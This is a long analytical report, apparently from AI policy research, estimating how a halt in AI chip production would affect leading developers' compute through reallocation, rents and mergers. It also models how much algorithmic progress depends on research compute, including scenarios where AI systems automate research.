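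Developers could still run existing models. New training runs would need approval above 10²² operations and be illegal above 10²⁴, about one five-hundredth of what xAI used to train Grok 4. Sixteen H100s would take about a year to perform 10²⁴ operations at their rated peak, and longer in practice. A group too small for inspectors to notice therefore could not quickly exceed the limit.

The concentration that makes chip supply fragile would also make a halt easier to enforce. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips through their narrow supply chain instead of searching for secret data centres, which are hard to detect. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, also considers new production much easier to track than chips already sold.

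Controls on hardware alone would become less effective as algorithms improved. If algorithmic efficiency rose 3-fold a year, a training run of 10²⁴ operations could match Grok 4's training in less than six years, and the small clusters outside the monitored data centres would become more capable at the same rate. Scher and colleagues would therefore also prohibit research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify, and would use interviews and whistleblowers to check compliance. Barnett argues that governments would probably need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. He adds that these would be much less effective if AI systems could do the research themselves.

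## How far can existing chips be moved into AI development?

If production stopped, a leading developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic could probably keep adding compute for up to a year by taking over chips that other companies now use. The leading developers as a group could keep growing at their usual pace for less time, perhaps half a year. After that, their compute would stay flat, like the world's total.

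### A larger share of a fixed stock

A developer's compute equals the installed stock multiplied by the developer's share of it, so it can grow even if the stock does not. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025 while the stock tripled, so its share rose by about a third. On a logarithmic scale, new chips accounted for about four fifths of OpenAI's growth and its rising share for the other fifth. If chip production halted, any further growth in OpenAI's compute would have to come from a larger share of the existing stock.

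Epoch AI gives an example of how long developers could keep increasing their share of the world's AI compute while chip production continues. If two developers together use 20% of that compute and quadruple their use every year while the total stock triples, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. If the stock were frozen, the same fourfold growth would bring them to 100% in 14 months.

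### Who uses the compute now

The table gives Epoch AI's median estimates for December 2025. The shares assume that 16 million H100-equivalents were running by then.

| Developer | Compute used (million H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Share of running stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 7% |
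| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 4% |
| All five | 6.1 | | 38% |

If chips take six months to install instead of three, only about 12 million were running, and the five developers' combined share was about half. The rest went to smaller language model developers, companies that run freely downloadable models, image and video generators, and the systems that choose posts and advertisements on social media.

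OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between research and development (R&D) and serving customers, so roughly 900,000 H100-equivalents went to R&D. The R&D share was higher in 2024, when most R&D compute went to experiments rather than final training runs.

Anthropic devotes a larger share of its compute spending to research. According to Epoch AI's reading of press reports, it spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and training in 2025 and $2.7 billion on compute for serving customers. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, less than a third of it on serving customers.

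Google and Meta publish less about how they divide their chips. Google's finance chief has said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute goes to Google Cloud, which rents chips to outsiders but also runs Google's Gemini models for businesses. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind's research and models use about 46% of Google's running chips, with an interval of 32% to 67%. Meta's AI lab probably gets about half of Meta's chips, and recommendation systems use most of the rest.

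These shares are a year old and have probably risen. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts OpenAI's spending growth at threefold a year, and each dollar buys more computing power every year. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15% to 20% of the running stock at the end of 2025. If they quadrupled their compute in 2026 while the stock grew 2.5- to 3-fold, they would end the year with a fifth to a third of it. A halt that began now would therefore leave a smaller share of the stock for them to take over than one that began a year ago.

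### The tenfold ceiling

A developer with 10% of the world's AI chips can increase its compute tenfold at most, by acquiring all the rest. If its compute grew fourfold a year, it would reach that limit in ln 10 / ln 4 = 1.66 years, or about 20 months.

For those 20 months, the developer's compute could grow exactly as it would have without a halt, while chip rents rose and everyone else's compute shrank. Then its growth would stop abruptly. Three years after the halt began, the developer would have 10 times its original compute instead of 64 times, and it would fall another month behind its no-halt path each month.

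No company could take all the existing chips, and several would be trying to get them at once. The table shows how quickly the gain falls under milder assumptions, though the final shares are guesses.

| Who expands | Share before | Share after | Gain | Equivalent at fourfold growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One developer, in theory | 10% | 100% | 10-fold | 20 months |
| One developer, at its rivals' expense | 10% | 40% | 4-fold | 12 months |
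| OpenAI and Anthropic together | 25% | 60% | 2.4-fold | 8 months |
| All five leading developers | 38% | 70% | 1.8-fold | 5 months |

The last two rows matter more than the first for overall AI progress, because a developer that gains chips from a close rival slows that rival down.

### Renting and buying from other owners

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, xAI's data centre in Memphis, and part of its successor, for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 holds about 300,000 H100-equivalents, so renting it gave Anthropic existing chips equal to a quarter of the compute it had at the end of 2025. By October, Anthropic's deals with SpaceX, xAI's parent company, were worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029 (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

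A halt would make such deals more valuable to the buyer and harder to get. Customers have reserved much of the world's cloud capacity under long-term contracts, so a newcomer would have to wait for a contract to expire or pay a customer to give one up. Epoch AI estimates that five companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Most of them also develop AI models, and Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could "prioritize their own compute needs", as Forlini reports.

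Owners could even take chips back from a leading developer. Either side can end Anthropic's contract with SpaceX at 90 days' notice, according to the investment research firm PitchBook (2026). It estimates that an emergency move would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion, assuming other computing capacity is available. Anthropic has begun to order its own chips and lease data centres for them. Owning chips would protect it better, but a halt would cut off any that had not yet arrived.

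Location limits what the extra chips can do. Thousands of small experiments and chatbots can run on chips in many places. A large training run works best on chips in one place, because they exchange results constantly and links between cities are slower than links within a building. One of the largest sites at the end of 2025, Amazon's campus for Anthropic in Indiana, had about 470,000 H100-equivalents. That was 40% of Anthropic's compute but only 3% of the world's. A developer that rented ten times as many chips therefore could not train a model ten times as large in the same time.

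Cloud companies typically rent out hundreds or a few thousand chips within days, but Epoch AI found that assembling hundreds of thousands in one place usually requires a new data centre, which takes one to two years to build. A halt would ease this constraint somewhat, because owners could move old chips from smaller sites into new data centres that the halt had left empty.

### Moving chips from customers to research

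If OpenAI still splits its compute evenly between research and products, as it did in 2025, it could double its research compute by shutting down its products. That is as much as it would gain in six months if its research compute grew fourfold a year. Anthropic would gain less because it already devotes most of its compute to research.

Closing products would also be very expensive. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic took in $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.4 billion on computing to serve customers. Moving all of that computing to research would have raised research compute by about 37%, but Anthropic would have lost nearly seven dollars in revenue for every dollar's worth of compute moved. Renting the same amount at three times the normal price would have been far cheaper. Developers would therefore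 probably cut free services and low-priced plans first and keep serving the customers who pay well.

A developer also doesn't control all the chips that serve its customers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run Anthropic's models for their own cloud customers, and this used roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025. The cloud companies operate those chips, so Anthropic may not be able to reassign them to research. Anthropic has also signed more multi-year contracts with businesses, and in June 2026 it still owed customers about $10.8 billion worth of service.

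Developers can also shift compute within research. Epoch AI argued that the time needed to build ever larger data centres would slow the growth of developers' total compute, but that training runs could still grow fivefold a year for another one to two years by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI's compute spending was then growing 2.2-fold a year, so the share going to training would have had to rise about 2.3-fold a year. If total compute were frozen, that share would have to rise fivefold a year. A developer that used a tenth of its compute for its largest training run would be using half after one year, and could then at most double that share. In the meantime, published training runs would show no slowdown, even as the compute left for experiments shrank.

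Outsiders could detect such a shift only if developers disclosed it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers report three things, including how they allocate their compute, and gives figures for Anthropic itself.

### Old chips, idle chips and mergers

Developers can also get more from the chips they have by matching them to the work. An older accelerator with little memory can run a small model or experiment, which frees a newer one for training. Anthropic has built software that distributes its work across Amazon's, Google's, Nvidia's and AMD's chips, but says this took years of investment. A developer whose programs run only on Nvidia's chips could not quickly use Amazon's. The gain from old chips would also be small at first, because they are a small part of the stock.

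Developers could also get more computation out of each chip. In an illustrative calculation, Epoch AI assumes that a training run gets 30% of its chips' rated speed. Raising that to 45% would have the same effect as adding 50% more chips, or three and a half months of growth at fourfold a year. Researchers could also use chips that sit idle at night while customers sleep. But developers already have strong reasons to do all this, so they have probably made the easy gains already. Anthropic, for instance, must pay for much of its reserved compute whether or not it uses it.

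Developers could pool their compute by merging. xAI and Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, already share Colossus to develop models together. If all five leading developers combined, the new project would have three and a half times OpenAI's compute, a gain equal to about 11 months of OpenAI's growth. Total research compute would not increase, but the partners could stop repeating each other's experiments. They would have to combine software written for different chips and share secrets with former rivals. Competition authorities might object, unless a government imposed the merger, for example after an attack on data centres.

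### What higher rents would do

GPU rents, which rose in early 2026 even though the supply of chips was growing fast, would probably rise much further in a halt.

Higher rents would have a modest direct effect on the leading developers' customers. Computing to serve customers cost Anthropic about 15% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, so if rents doubled and the company passed on only the extra cost, its prices would rise by about 15%. Scarcity would raise them more. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. Demand growing that fast would soon exceed what a fixed number of chips could serve, and prices would rise until some customers stopped buying.

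Total use could still grow, because if algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the same chips could answer about three times as many requests of the same quality. The users most likely to lose out are those who rent chips at short notice and earn little from them, such as start-ups, universities and free image generators. Companies that use their chips for advertising would be harder to outbid. Meta, for example, would have little reason to give up the chips behind its recommendations, which support a business that brings in more than $200 billion a year.

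Research is more exposed to compute rental prices than customer service is, because it uses more compute and brings in no revenue until later. Anthropic's results for the third quarter of 2026 give a mild example. The ratio of its revenue to its compute spending fell from 2.08 to 1.72, which the company attributed mainly to $5 billion of expensive short-term compute, according to Sacra, which researches private companies. At a ratio of 1.72, a 72% rise in the price of all its compute would have consumed all its revenue before it had paid any staff. Long-term contracts at fixed prices would delay such a rise, and the company could charge its customers more.

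Anthropic could also draw on its savings. It had $131 billion on hand (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*) and was spending nearly $10 billion a quarter on compute. Even with no revenue, it could pay for more than three years of compute at that rate, or about 20 months if prices doubled. Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, argues from Anthropic's expansion that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the leading developers' compute, even when they can buy new chips.

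A halt might even leave AI companies with more money to spend on existing chips. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem* that Anthropic had commitments of more than $895 billion, mostly for infrastructure, with about $448 billion due before the end of 2030. If its contracts excused it from paying for chips that suppliers could not deliver, Anthropic could use the money to bid for existing ones, and its rivals would be doing the same. Much of the extra spending would then go to chip owners as higher rent, without adding any compute.

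Companies that own their chips, such as Google, would avoid the higher bills but face a similar choice. Google could rent out each chip at a record price instead of letting DeepMind use it for experiments. If investors came to doubt that research would pay off without new chips, Google might choose to rent out more of its chips.

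## How much algorithmic progress comes from having more compute?

If AI researchers had to work with a fifth of their present compute, they would probably find better algorithms about half as fast. Estimates run from a third of the present speed to almost two thirds, and most are informed guesses. Two years after a halt in chip production, the world would have less than a fifth of the compute it would otherwise have had, although the halt would not take existing compute away from anyone.

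Compute affects algorithmic progress in two ways. Some improvements save a larger share of the compute in larger training runs, so they become more valuable as runs grow. Researchers also find improvements by running experiments, which need chips.

### How researchers measure algorithmic efficiency

Researchers express the benefit of a new method as a "compute-equivalent gain". A method that needs half the computation for the same result has a twofold gain. The result may be a benchmark score or the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text.

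Researchers estimate the yearly rate of algorithmic progress either by tracking how much compute models need over time to reach a fixed score, or by fitting a statistical model that relates score, compute and release date. Both methods require the training compute of many models, which developers rarely publish. With so few data points, a single pair of models can give an absurd answer. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute, which would imply a 240-million-fold gain over a year if the same gain occurred every month.

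Anson Ho of Epoch AI collected the main estimates in February 2026. In the best known, *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) found that the computation needed for a given performance fell about 3-fold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimated a 6-fold annual reduction with its main method and larger reductions with two others. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimated 3-fold, and Scher (2025) found a median of 16-fold.

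| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Range given |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | 3-fold | 2 to 40 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, main method | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, direct comparison of models | 10-fold | 2 to 400 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, simple regression | 20-fold | 7 to 40 |
| Scher, 2025 | 16-fold | 2 to 200 |

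Barnett reports that estimates of algorithmic progress range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. Ho's best guess is 10-fold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. At 10-fold, chip growth of 2.5-fold a year would account for only 28% of the growth in effective compute, compared with 45% at 3-fold. So if algorithms improved independently of compute, a halt in chip production would matter less under the faster estimates.

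The estimates differ partly because their assumptions do. The 2024 study assumed that all developers had equally good algorithms at any given date, but some have better ones. If those developers also use more compute, a statistical model can misattribute the effect of one to the other. Parker Whitfill argued that the true growth rate might be as low as one-ninth of the study's estimate.

Another difficulty is distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. This apparent gain of more than thirtyfold leaves out the compute used to train the teacher.

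These estimates also count better training data as algorithmic progress, and Ho thinks it may account for most of that progress. A 10-fold yearly gain would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which was released almost six years earlier. The differences between the two networks' designs are too small to explain a gain that large.

Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. He has access to figures that outsiders lack. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took under 10²⁶ operations to train, less than a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. But Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

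Both statements make sense if most research compute goes into finding better methods rather than into the final training run. The roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents that Anthropic used at the end of 2025 could perform 10²⁶ operations in under two days at 30% of their rated speed. You estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Final training runs of that size can explain very little of the increase.

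### Improvements that pay off at large scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested how much past algorithmic gains depended on scale. They took a small Transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models, replaced one modern component at a time with an older one, and measured how much more computation the network needed to reach the same loss. Most of the modern components reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two.

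The gains also overlapped. Gundlach and colleagues compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time. If the separate gains had multiplied together, the Transformer would have been 21.7 times as efficient, but they measured 7.9 times.

They then trained networks with between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). DeepSeek-V3, by comparison, has 671 billion. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the Transformer to reach an easy loss target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one, so the benefit of switching to Transformers grew with scale. A Transformer without the tested improvements made since 2017 lagged behind the modern one by about the same factor at every size.

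Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that switching from LSTMs to early Transformers made training 352 times as efficient at 1.3 × 10²² operations, which they take as the scale of notable models in 2023. A further 3.7-fold gain came from a change in how developers divide computation between a bigger network and more training text. Kaplan's team published rules in 2020 that favoured bigger networks, but a 2022 DeepMind study of a model called Chinchilla found that developers should increase network size and training text equally. The two rules give similar results at the sizes Kaplan's team tested but diverge in larger runs.

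The other improvements that Gundlach and colleagues counted together gave only a 2.6-fold gain. The total gain between 2012 and 2023 was about 3,360-fold (2.1-fold a year), compared with 22,000-fold in the 2024 study. Measured logarithmically, 88% of the total gain comes from the two changes whose value grows with scale.

This matters for a halt because growth in compute can look like algorithmic progress. Suppose developers keep using one Transformer design while their training runs grow 4.1-fold a year. The design's efficiency relative to LSTMs would rise by about 63% a year, because its advantage over them grows with scale, but its efficiency relative to an ordinary Transformer would not rise. If a halt froze the size of training runs, the 63% annual gain would stop.

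Researchers at the University of Chicago's XLab reached a similar conclusion in tests that Epoch AI published in 2025. They used a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2, about a ninth of the full model's size, and measured how much computation each improvement saved in reaching the same loss. Three improvements that work at any scale together reduced the computation needed by a factor of 3.5. These were a better way of encoding word order, a faster way of running the attention calculation, and layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a stable range. Multi-query attention, which saves memory in large models, saved no computation in training this small one.

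The XLab team used published results to estimate that the Transformer itself gives a 10- to 50-fold gain at large scale. They estimated that improvements of this kind account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative historical gain. But their own experiment tested only one size of network, so their evidence that the largest gains depend on scale comes from earlier papers.

Gundlach and colleagues tested several sizes but had to extrapolate across about five orders of magnitude. Better settings for the LSTM might also have narrowed the gap. Their experiments did not cover training data or post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to reason and follow instructions. Post-training has produced some of the largest recent gains.

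Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses an earlier version of the same paper to estimate how much efficiency would have risen with fixed training compute. From 2017 to 2025, efficiency rose 21,400-fold as training runs grew, doubling every 7 months (3.3-fold a year). In runs held at 10¹⁸ operations, it would have risen only 155-fold, doubling every 13 months (1.9-fold a year). Even that slower growth comes almost entirely from the switch to Transformers.

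A halt would hold training runs at a far larger size than 10¹⁸ operations, so the 1.9-fold rate does not predict progress after a halt. Some newer methods give much larger gains at that larger size. Gundlach and colleagues credit mixture-of-experts, which uses only part of a network for each word, with a fixed twofold gain. But Forethought cites two other studies that found gains of 7-fold at 10²² operations and 20-fold at 10²⁰, and in both the gain rose with scale. There are no comparable measurements for reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which is now central to post-training. Forethought expects its gains to depend on scale too, because small models rarely find a right answer to learn from.

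Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, argues that this effect distorts recent estimates much less than historical ones, because a company's training runs grow only a little from one year to the next. In Davidson's invented example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the new model, so the new methods seem 3.3 times as efficient. At the 2025 scale, they might be only 2.5 times as efficient. The larger run would then account for about a quarter of the apparent progress, measured on a logarithmic scale.

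Davidson's argument is persuasive for rates that companies measure from one year to the next, but averages that reach back to LSTMs are much more vulnerable to the problem. In a halt, known methods would keep the advantage they already have at today's scale. That advantage would eventually stop growing, but it could grow for a while longer because developers could still enlarge their biggest training runs on existing chips.

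### Experiments also need chips

To test an idea, a researcher trains a model with it and another without it, often at several sizes. With fewer chips, researchers can test fewer ideas or must test them in smaller runs. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, expresses this as a formula:

speed of algorithmic research = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

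Here, labour means how fast the staff work, including any help from AI. Doubling both inputs makes research twice as fast, while doubling only compute makes it about 37% faster. Greenblatt chose the exponents by judgement, and he also considers values from 0.3 to 0.7 plausible for compute. With his central value of 0.45, cutting compute to a fifth slows research by a factor of 5^0.45, or about two.

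The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, assumes a slightly weaker response. In its model, a tenfold increase in experiment compute raises research effort 2.5-fold, which implies an exponent of 0.4.

Greenblatt expects a compute shortage to slow algorithmic progress more once AI systems do all the research. The AI researchers would run on the same chips as their experiments, so a shortage would reduce both. Losing four fifths of the researchers would slow progress less than running each one at a fifth of its speed, because many researchers working in parallel duplicate effort and wait for one another. Taking this into account, Greenblatt estimates that a fivefold cut in compute would then slow algorithmic progress about 3.5-fold.

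| Assumption | Exponent on compute | Research speed with a fifth of the compute | Research speed after a two-year halt, compared with no halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research, low | 0.3 | 62% | 58% |
| AI Futures Project | 0.4 | 53% | 48% |
| Redwood Research, central | 0.45 | 48% | 44% |
| Redwood Research, high | 0.7 | 32% | 28% |
| Greenblatt, fully automated research | about 0.78 | 29% | 24% |

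The last column assumes that without a halt, research compute would have grown 2.5-fold a year, like the world's stock of compute. It compares the speed of research during a halt with the speed it would have reached with that growth, not with its speed when the halt began. With the same chips and staff, researchers could run as many experiments as before, but their progress would depend on how quickly ideas become harder to find.

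All these figures assume that more labour can partly make up for missing compute. This is plausible for small shortages, since researchers can choose their experiments more carefully. It may fail for large ones, when researchers already have more ideas than they can test and adding more researchers only produces more untested ideas. Greenblatt trusts the formula for changes of up to about 30-fold. If compute would otherwise have grown 2.5-fold a year, a halt would create a 30-fold shortage after about three years and eight months.

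### Why history doesn't separate the causes

Since 2012, AI developers have used more compute, hired more researchers and improved their algorithms at the same time, so it is hard to tell from past data how much each input contributed.

Suppose efficiency has grown 3-fold a year while training compute has grown 4.1-fold. Algorithms might improve 3-fold each year regardless of compute, or efficiency might depend only on compute, rising in proportion to compute^0.78. Both explanations fit past growth equally well, because 4.1^0.78 is about 3. But in a halt, efficiency would keep growing 3-fold a year under the first explanation and stop growing under the second. The 2024 study assumed that efficiency improves steadily with time, so its 3-fold rate can't be used to determine which explanation is right.

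Ho observed in early 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and Kaplan's figures for Claude fit that pattern. This is good evidence against the view that progress comes mainly from larger training runs. But developers' total compute was still growing fast, so it is only weak evidence that research can do without more chips.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying whether AI had sped up Anthropic's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the findings. Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI assistance.

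The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that much of the company's speed-up came from growth in research compute rather than from AI. If AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had a strong incentive to give them more chips to test their extra ideas. Accounting for those chips reduces AI's share of the speed-up to less than half.

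Under Greenblatt's formula, AI would have to make labour about 3.5 times as productive to double the speed of research without extra compute, but only twice as productive if research compute also doubled. A halt in chip production would leave Anthropic with its AI assistants but stop the growth in chips that may have made them so useful.

Even the contribution of labour is hard to measure. Anthropic reported a fourfold productivity gain from its model Mythos Preview, based on a survey of its staff. Greenblatt guessed that the benefit was closer to employees working 1.55 times as fast. Using his figure in the formula instead of Anthropic's would lower the speed-up in algorithmic research from 2.1-fold to 1.3-fold.

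Companies could narrow the uncertainty by trying each year's new methods at the previous year's scale, as Davidson suggests, and publishing the results. A deliberate cut in research compute would be a more direct test. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes moving chips from capabilities research to safety work and serving customers. In its example, capabilities research falls from 64% to 19% of a company's compute. With an exponent of 0.45, research would slow to about 58% of its former speed. A much larger or smaller slowdown would mean the exponent is wrong.

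### What researchers can find in small runs

There is a good case that a halt would do little to slow algorithmic progress. Researchers usually test an idea in small runs, plot how its advantage changes with size, and extrapolate to larger models. They can therefore predict fairly well how the idea will perform before a company uses it in its largest model. On this view, research needs many modest experiments, and the chips already installed could run those for years.

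The results of Gundlach and colleagues offer some support. The Transformer is the clearest example of an improvement that gains value with scale, but it was already 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM in runs of around 10¹⁵ operations, which an H100 at its rated peak performs in half a second. Researchers with very little compute could have seen that Transformers were better, even if they could not have seen how much their advantage would grow with scale.

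Small runs can also mislead. Kaplan's team drew its 2020 rules from small models, and later researchers blamed the error partly on the models' size. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". The opposite mistake is harder to notice, because a method that does nothing in a small run, or makes the model slightly worse, may never be tried in a large one. For example, training a model the size of GPT-2 to reason step by step would probably have been a waste of effort.

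The runs that researchers call small have also grown. Davidson has pointed out that algorithmic progress did not slow even though few developers could afford runs at the largest scale. In a reply published by Epoch AI, Henry Josephson, who led the XLab tests, argued that leading companies now run "small" experiments on dozens or hundreds of H100s, far more compute than most researchers could use a few years ago. Progress in small runs may therefore still have depended on growing compute.

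During a halt, though, the amount of compute researchers already have would matter more than how they got it. GPT-3, OpenAI's flagship model in 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train. In 2025, OpenAI devoted about 900,000 H100-equivalents to research. Running at 30% of their rated speed, these could perform that many operations about every ten minutes. Researchers would therefore still be able to run experiments that were once the largest in the world as a matter of routine throughout a halt.

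If chip production stopped, researchers would not gain access to methods whose benefits appear only above today's scale. Forethought describes these as pools of ideas that open up as training runs grow. Nobody knows how many useful ideas remain to be found at the scales already reached. Leading developers have had little time to explore their newest and largest scales, so they could probably keep finding improvements there for some time after the halt.

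## How fast can software improve on a stock that no longer grows?

If research compute stopped growing, algorithms would keep improving, but probably by a smaller factor each year. In the standard model, software that had been getting 3 times as efficient every year would improve about 4- to 7-fold over the next three years, compared with 27-fold at the old rate. AI systems that do research could reduce this slowdown, and some researchers think such systems could even make progress speed up on fixed hardware.

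### The law of idea production

The law of idea production used earlier for economic growth goes back to a 1995 paper by Jones. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, apply this law to AI by treating research compute as the effort:

dA/dt = c A^(1−β) E^λ

Here *A* is algorithmic efficiency, *E* is research compute and *c* is a constant. As before, *λ* measures how strongly progress responds to extra effort, and *β* measures how fast ideas get harder to find.

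Dividing by *A* gives the growth rate of efficiency, cE^λ/A^β, which rises with research compute and falls as efficiency improves. If *E* grows at a constant rate, the growth rate of *A* settles at the level where E^λ and A^β grow equally fast. Efficiency then grows at λ/β times the rate of research compute. For example, if compute grows 2.5-fold a year and efficiency 3-fold, λ/β is ln 3 / ln 2.5, or about 1.2. In this model, developers have kept up the 3-fold rate only by using more and more compute.

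We can estimate the ratio of *λ* to *β* from past growth, but the effect of a freeze depends on *β* itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) assumes that total research effort, counting staff and compute, has tripled each year. If doubling that effort doubles the speed of research, *β* is 1 when efficiency grows 3-fold a year, about 0.6 when it grows 6-fold and about 0.5 when it grows 10-fold.

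Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, average estimates for three fields of AI research and get 1.40 for *λ* and 1.01 for *β*. Epoch AI's Ho and Whitfill, who made the underlying estimates in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, warn that the data are shakier than most people realise. A *β* between 0.5 and 1 is a reasonable working range.

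### When research compute stops growing

If *E* is constant and efficiency is growing at a rate *g* when the freeze begins, the law becomes dA/dt = gA^(1−β), with *A* measured relative to its starting level. A^β then rises by the same amount, βg, every year, so

A(t)/A(0) = (1 + βgt)^(1/β)

If *β* is 1, efficiency grows linearly. A 3-fold yearly rate gives *g* = 1.1, so each year adds 1.1 times the starting level, a shrinking share of the total.

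| Gain in efficiency on frozen compute | After 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 2.1-fold | 3.2-fold | 4.3-fold | 6.5-fold |
| β = 0.5 | 2.4-fold | 4.4-fold | 7.0-fold | 14-fold |
| β = 0.2, Jones's value for Moore's law | 2.7-fold | 6.2-fold | 13-fold | 41-fold |
| Old rate continues | 3-fold | 9-fold | 27-fold | 243-fold |

Faster progress before the freeze would continue only in part. If efficiency had been growing 6-fold a year and *β* were 0.6, efficiency would rise 11-fold in the three years after the freeze began, compared with 216-fold at the earlier pace.

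The slowdown is gradual. Algorithms improve as fast on the first day of the freeze as on the day before, and the growth rate halves after 1/(βg) years, which is 11 months if *β* is 1 and 22 months if it is 0.5. In a real halt the slowdown would also start later, because operators would still be installing chips they had already bought and the leading developers could take over chips from other users for perhaps half a year.

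Algorithms would also keep falling further behind their old path after chip production resumed. Suppose output stops for two years and then resumes where it stopped, and research compute follows the installed stock. With *β* at 1, algorithms are almost a year behind when production resumes, a year and a half behind one year later, and nearly 22 months behind two years later. Eventually both algorithms and effective compute are the full two years behind. The smaller delays calculated earlier for such a halt are lower limits in this model, because they were calculated with algorithms improving at their old pace.

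Research also depends on labour. Whitfill and colleagues give a version of the law that includes human labour, in which hiring can sustain some growth after compute stops growing. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, cites growth in OpenAI's staff of about 2.3-fold a year. If labour has an exponent of 0.55, as in Greenblatt's formula for the speed of research, and past effort and efficiency both tripled each year, hiring at that rate would keep efficiency growing about 1.6-fold a year. But five years of it would multiply the staff more than 60-fold, and only AI systems could supply that much labour.

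### AI researchers on fixed hardware

When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes the supply of AI labour as CA, the compute devoted to running AI researchers multiplied by its efficiency. If this labour is the only research effort, the law becomes

dA/dt = c C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

and the growth rate of *A* varies with A^(λ−β). If *λ* is larger than *β*, each improvement adds more to the research workforce than it adds to the difficulty of the next improvement, and progress accelerates on frozen hardware. If the two are equal, progress keeps its old pace. If *λ* is smaller, progress slows. Researchers usually state the condition as *r* > 1, where *r* is λ/β.

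Chan and colleagues' averages give an *r* of about 1.4, so each doubling of efficiency takes 76% as long as the one before. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, they find that progress would be more than ten times as fast after about 17 months.

This calculation depends on some generous assumptions. Two of the three 90% intervals behind the averages include values of *r* below 1. The data also come from years when compute was growing fast. Chan and colleagues expect *r* to be lower when compute is fixed, which is the relevant case for a halt.

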